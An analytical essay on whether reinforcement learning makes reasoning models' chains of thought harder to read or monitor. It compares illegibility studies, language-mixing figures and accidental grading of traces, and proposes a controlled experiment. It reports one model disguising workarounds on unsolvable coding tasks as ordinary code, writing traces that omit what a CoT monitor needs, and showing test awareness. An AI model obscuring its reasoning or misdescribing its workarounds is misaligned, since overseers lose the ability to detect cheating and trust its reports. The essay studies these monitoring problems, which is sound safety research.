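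Two finished models usually differ in much more than their size or amount of RL. Their pretraining text differs, which affects the languages and shorthand that can appear in their traces. One may have started RL as a base model and the other after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Some models had no RL of their own and were trained by distillation, which means imitating a larger model's traces. Trace lengths also differ, and some developers train on the trace itself, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Companies seldom publish how much RL they used.

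Differences between model families can reverse the apparent effect of size. Suppose one company's models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and illegibility scores of 3.0 and 2.5. Another company's models have 200 billion and 600 billion parameters and scores of 4.5 and 4.0. A plot of all four would suggest that larger models write less readable reasoning traces, even though each company's larger model writes more readable traces than its smaller one.

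### Jose's two statements about size

In the conference abstract of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose writes that larger models "within the same training paradigm" tend to produce more illegible reasoning. But in his post about the study, he writes that whether a reasoning model has illegible traces seems "mostly uncorrelated with its size", and he uses this to argue that illegibility isn't just a failure to stay coherent over a long text.

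The two statements can both be true, because the post is about whether a model writes any illegible text, while the abstract is about how much illegible text it writes compared with similarly trained models. But the abstract doesn't define "training paradigm", and the evidence for its claim depends on that definition.

| Model | Parameters | Average illegibility | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
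| R1-Zero | 671 billion | 4.59 | RL only |
| R1 | 671 billion | 4.30 | fine-tuning and RL |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 3.78 | fine-tuning and RL |
| Two distillations of R1 | 70 billion or fewer | about 3.3 | imitation of R1's outputs |

If the paradigm is outcome-based RL in general, R1-Zero and R1 support the abstract's claim because they are larger than QwQ and score higher, but they come from a different company with its own data and recipe. The six Claude models can't be compared by size because Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes. If the paradigm is one company's recipe, R1-Zero and R1 can't test the claim because they are the same size. The distillations are smaller than R1 and score lower, but they were trained by imitation, so the training method could explain their lower scores.

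DeepSeek-V3 fits the post better because it is as large as R1-Zero, yet Jose found that it almost never wrote illegible text. QwQ also supports the post because it is much smaller than R1 but still writes illegible traces.

"Size" is also ambiguous here. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to produce each token, while QwQ uses all 32 billion of its parameters, so by that count the two models are almost the same size.

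The bigger problem is that R1's score depends on which company hosts the model. R1 averaged 2.28 on Novita, which is 1.5 points below QwQ and about 1 point below R1's own distillations. If the table used that score, R1-Zero would be the only large model in it with a high score, and nobody has checked R1-Zero's score with a second provider. The distillations' scores could also depend on the host.

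QwQ and Qwen3 235B are a somewhat fairer pair because both come from Alibaba's Qwen team. But their base models are from different generations, so their traces could differ for reasons other than size. Jose's study is therefore weak evidence that larger models produce less readable traces.

### One recipe on ten base models

Applying the same RL to several base models is a better way to study the effects of size and starting model. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, training ten models with GRPO and the same hyperparameters. The ten included five general Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and others from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They trained each model on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no reward for format.

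Accuracy rose in all ten models, and responses lengthened in nine. For most models, fewer than 5% of responses reached the length limit. Mistral-7B-v0.1's responses reached it much more often, and when Zeng and colleagues read them, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages. They describe no such problem in the Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, so small size alone doesn't explain the gibberish.

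Mistral-7B's average accuracy still rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, and its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 21% to 75%. Judged only by these results, the run would have seemed to go well. Response lengths wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since they also rose in the healthy runs.

Differences in the training recipe could also explain the results, because the recipe was not quite identical across starting models. Zeng and colleagues matched the difficulty of the training problems to each model's ability and gave simpler prompts to four of the weaker models, including Mistral-7B. In a separate comparison, Mistral-7B performed worse as its training problems got harder, and on the hardest set its responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate and gave longer responses when it trained on harder problems. A team that tested only one of these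 models could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Fine-tuning a model before RL also changed how its reasoning developed. Zeng and colleagues found that RL from the base Mistral-Small-24B model raised the share of responses that checked their work or backtracked from almost zero to about 50%. They also ran RL on copies that they had first fine-tuned on short worked solutions. The copy fine-tuned for 500 steps checked its work less often in the later part of RL. If a judge penalises backtracking, its readability scores might therefore fall during RL from the base model but not during RL from the fine-tuned copy.

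None of this measures readability directly. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label kinds of reasoning, and they found the gibberish by inspection. On most tests, they also ran the starting models with greedy decoding and the trained models at temperature 1.0. Comparing readability before and after RL would therefore require regenerating the traces at the same temperature.

Even so, the results are good evidence that models can respond very differently to nearly the same RL. When two companies' finished models differ in readability, the difference could have come from their base models.

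### Language mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex

Comparing successive models from one company removes some of these differences, but often fewer than one would expect from the version numbers. One example is the jump in language mixing from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives figures from Apollo Research.

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
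|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

In a trace of 10,000 tokens, these shares come to about 1.6, 1.2 and 55 tokens. The share fell slightly between the first two models and then rose about 46-fold, so it did not increase steadily from one version to the next.

The models also had different purposes. GPT-5.3-Codex is built for long programming tasks, and OpenAI describes it as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2. In part of its RL, a simulated user made conflicting edits to the code, and the model earned reward for leaving them alone. A language-mixing figure for GPT-5.2-Codex would have made a closer comparison, but the card doesn't include one.

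The card also doesn't state how much RL each model had. It doesn't list the tasks, number of traces or sampling settings used for these figures, so it is unclear whether Apollo held them fixed. For GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo tested a near-final version that OpenAI calls representative.

Many of the foreign words made sense in context, replacing English words in otherwise English reasoning. A bilingual reader might follow such a trace easily. Apollo also found more of these words when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so a few bad traces could account for much of the average. For example, if all traces were equally long, 1% were stuck in loops, and half the tokens in those traces were non-Latin, they alone would produce a share of 0.5%.

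### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured monitorability, not readability, so the result does not show that newer models write less readable traces.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test. Each model performs a task, and a monitor model answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it occurred and how often it correctly reports that it did not occur. When the monitor could see only the task and the trace, it scored lower with Astra than with Sol for most trace lengths.

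Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some traces were empty or nearly so. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, but it remained in two others. In one of those two, which concerns health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of the change. Such traces can mislead the monitor even when they are readable.

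OpenAI found that, on programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described its own as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible". It attributes most of the gap between the two models' short traces on these tasks to where the monitor drew the line between honest and dishonest behaviour, and only some of it to wording.

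The choice of monitor may also have exaggerated the gap. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being compared, and Sol may interpret its own style more easily. Repeating the test with a monitor from another developer would help check this.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does, also complicates the comparison. At medium effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's, so the same setting didn't produce the same amount of reasoning in both models. The setting can also change what a trace contains. In a separate evaluation, Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort.

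The models may also differ in architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without showing it in the reasoning trace. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared other companies would take the technique further, but they did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

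The system card also reports that Astra's ability to control features of its own trace, which OpenAI tests by giving it instructions about how to reason, increased over the course of RL. OpenAI had not seen this to the same extent in earlier models. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase and fairly confident that it did not train on the traces directly to any significant extent. A trend within one run is better evidence about RL than a difference between two products. But a model can gain control over its traces without its traces becoming less readable, so this is not direct evidence for the dose-response claim.

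The rewards used to train earlier OpenAI models may have depended partly on their traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that, during part of the RL for some recent models, the models that assigned rewards had access to the traces. If this kept an older model's traces readable and OpenAI then fixed the error, the next model's traces might have been less readable even with the same amount of RL.

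### Why are Claude's traces easy to read?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why Claude was the exception in Jose's study, and all three could be partly true.

Jose suggests that Anthropic may have used less RL to teach its models extended reasoning, because Claude gained less from writing a trace than other leading models did. This evidence is fairly indirect, since a model that already does well without a trace has less to gain from one, however much RL it has had.

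The blogger nostalgebraist, who reran Jose's R1 experiment, favors the explanation that Claude already had a clear style before RL. Starting with Claude 4.5, Anthropic reportedly stopped scoring traces directly but still fine-tuned its newer models on traces from older ones. RL may then have put little pressure on the newer models to abandon the clear style they had already learned. On this view, readability depends on the details of training, and outcome-based RL doesn't strongly push traces to become more or less readable.

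Schoen, who co-wrote the post on metagaming in o3, thinks it is more likely that training pressure reached Claude's traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two errors. The larger one, for which it cites Anthropic's risk update on Claude Mythos, exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The other affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

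These errors can't explain Jose's results, because he published his study in 2025 and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. For the older models he tested, Anthropic's direct scoring of traces is a more plausible source of pressure. The explanations also overlap. If newer models inherited their style from traces that Anthropic had once scored, their good starting point came partly from training on traces.

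Exposing 8% of traces to the system that assigns rewards could be enough to affect their style. Suppose that system subtracts 0.5 whenever it sees an unreadable trace. With 8% of traces exposed, being unreadable would lower a trace's reward by 0.04 on average. That is small compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, but the reward for correctness is the same for clear and garbled traces that reach the same answer. A small, consistent penalty might therefore determine the style. But nobody has shown that Anthropic's system penalised unreadable traces at all.

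nostalgebraist points out that training on traces can also backfire, as it seems to have done when OpenAI fine-tuned o3 on traces during safety training. Schoen replies that imitating examples and scoring traces during RL are different kinds of pressure, so a surprise with one says little about the other. This seems right, but it also means that o3 can't tell us what exposure did to Claude.

The disagreement extends to which model is unusual. In nostalgebraist's experience, o3 is the outlier, and traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families are much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models probably had more RL than o3. Schoen answers that outsiders don't know what training these companies applied to their traces, so the traces' readability isn't evidence either way.

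nostalgebraist objects that this reasoning could protect the claim from any result. An unreadable model would count as evidence that RL causes drift by default, while a readable one would only suggest that its developer had taken countermeasures.

How much a readable model should count depends on how common countermeasures are. Suppose that, if drift is the default, every model drifts unless its developer prevents it, and that countermeasures always work. If drift is not the default, every model stays readable. When developers use countermeasures on a share c of models, the evidence from n unrelated readable models changes the odds as follows:

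new odds of default drift = old odds × cⁿ

If c is 0.9, ten readable models lower the probability of default drift from 50% to about 26%. If c is 0.5, they lower it to about 0.1%. Schoen is therefore right that readable models are weak evidence if nearly all developers train on traces, but they are still some evidence unless every developer does. The example favors nostalgebraist's side by treating the models as unrelated, since companies may train on similar data or on one another's outputs.

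The same caution applies to models with unreadable reasoning traces. Another participant in the discussion argued that o3 and the GPT-5 models should count as one piece of evidence, because the later models probably inherited some of o3's habits.

R1-Zero should be a useful test, since DeepSeek did not reward readability when training it. Schoen cites DeepSeek's account of the model's poor readability. nostalgebraist replies that R1-Zero is still far more readable than o3, and that Jose's scores for R1-Zero and R1 were close, which would suggest that DeepSeek's measures to improve readability achieved little. But replacing R1's score with the one from Novita widens the gap from 0.3 points to 2.3. If R1-Zero's score is accurate, those measures may have helped a lot, which favors Schoen. However, R1-Zero's score also came from Jose's study, so it could be too high as well.

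### A comparison that would separate the causes

To separate the effect of size from other differences between models, researchers could train three sizes of model from each of two families, such as Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 base models with 1, 4 and 27 billion. Five seeds for each model would make 30 runs. Every run would use the same questions, reward, length limit and sampling temperature, and would stop after the same number of sampled traces, say 80,000. The researchers would score the readability of traces from the starting model and several checkpoints in every run, then compare how much it changed at each size.

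Suppose the change in readability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points out of 100. The difference between the smallest and largest models in one family would then have a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Averaging the difference over both families would narrow this to about ±4. The researchers should still report each family separately, because a decline with size in one and an improvement in the other could cancel out in the average.

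The same number of traces won't give every model the same amount of training signal. In the *SimpleRL-Zoo* tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% of school mathematics problems before RL, while Mistral-7B solved 21%. If every question were equally hard for a given model and the model sampled eight answers to each, all eight would be correct on 36% of Qwen's questions and wrong on 15% of Mistral's. Those questions would contribute nothing to a GRPO update. Researchers could give each model questions that it initially solves about half the time, but then the models would train on different questions. Ideally, they would run the comparison both ways and check whether the effect of size stays the same.

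One size from each family could also test the explanations for Claude's readable traces. The researchers would train four versions of each model:

| | Rewards ignore the trace | A grader sees 8% of traces |
|---|---|---|
| RL from the base model | A | B |
| Fine-tuning on readable traces, then RL | C | D |

The 30 runs already include version A, so running the other three versions with five seeds each would add 30 more. If a good starting point is enough, C should stay readable as the amount of RL increases, even though nothing rewards clear writing. If pressure from the grader matters more, B should stay more readable than A, and D more readable than C. If less RL explains Claude's traces, A should be readable after a small amount of RL and become less readable with more. If A stays readable throughout, the other versions have no drift to prevent in these models, and the researchers would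 need more RL or a different base model to test the explanations.
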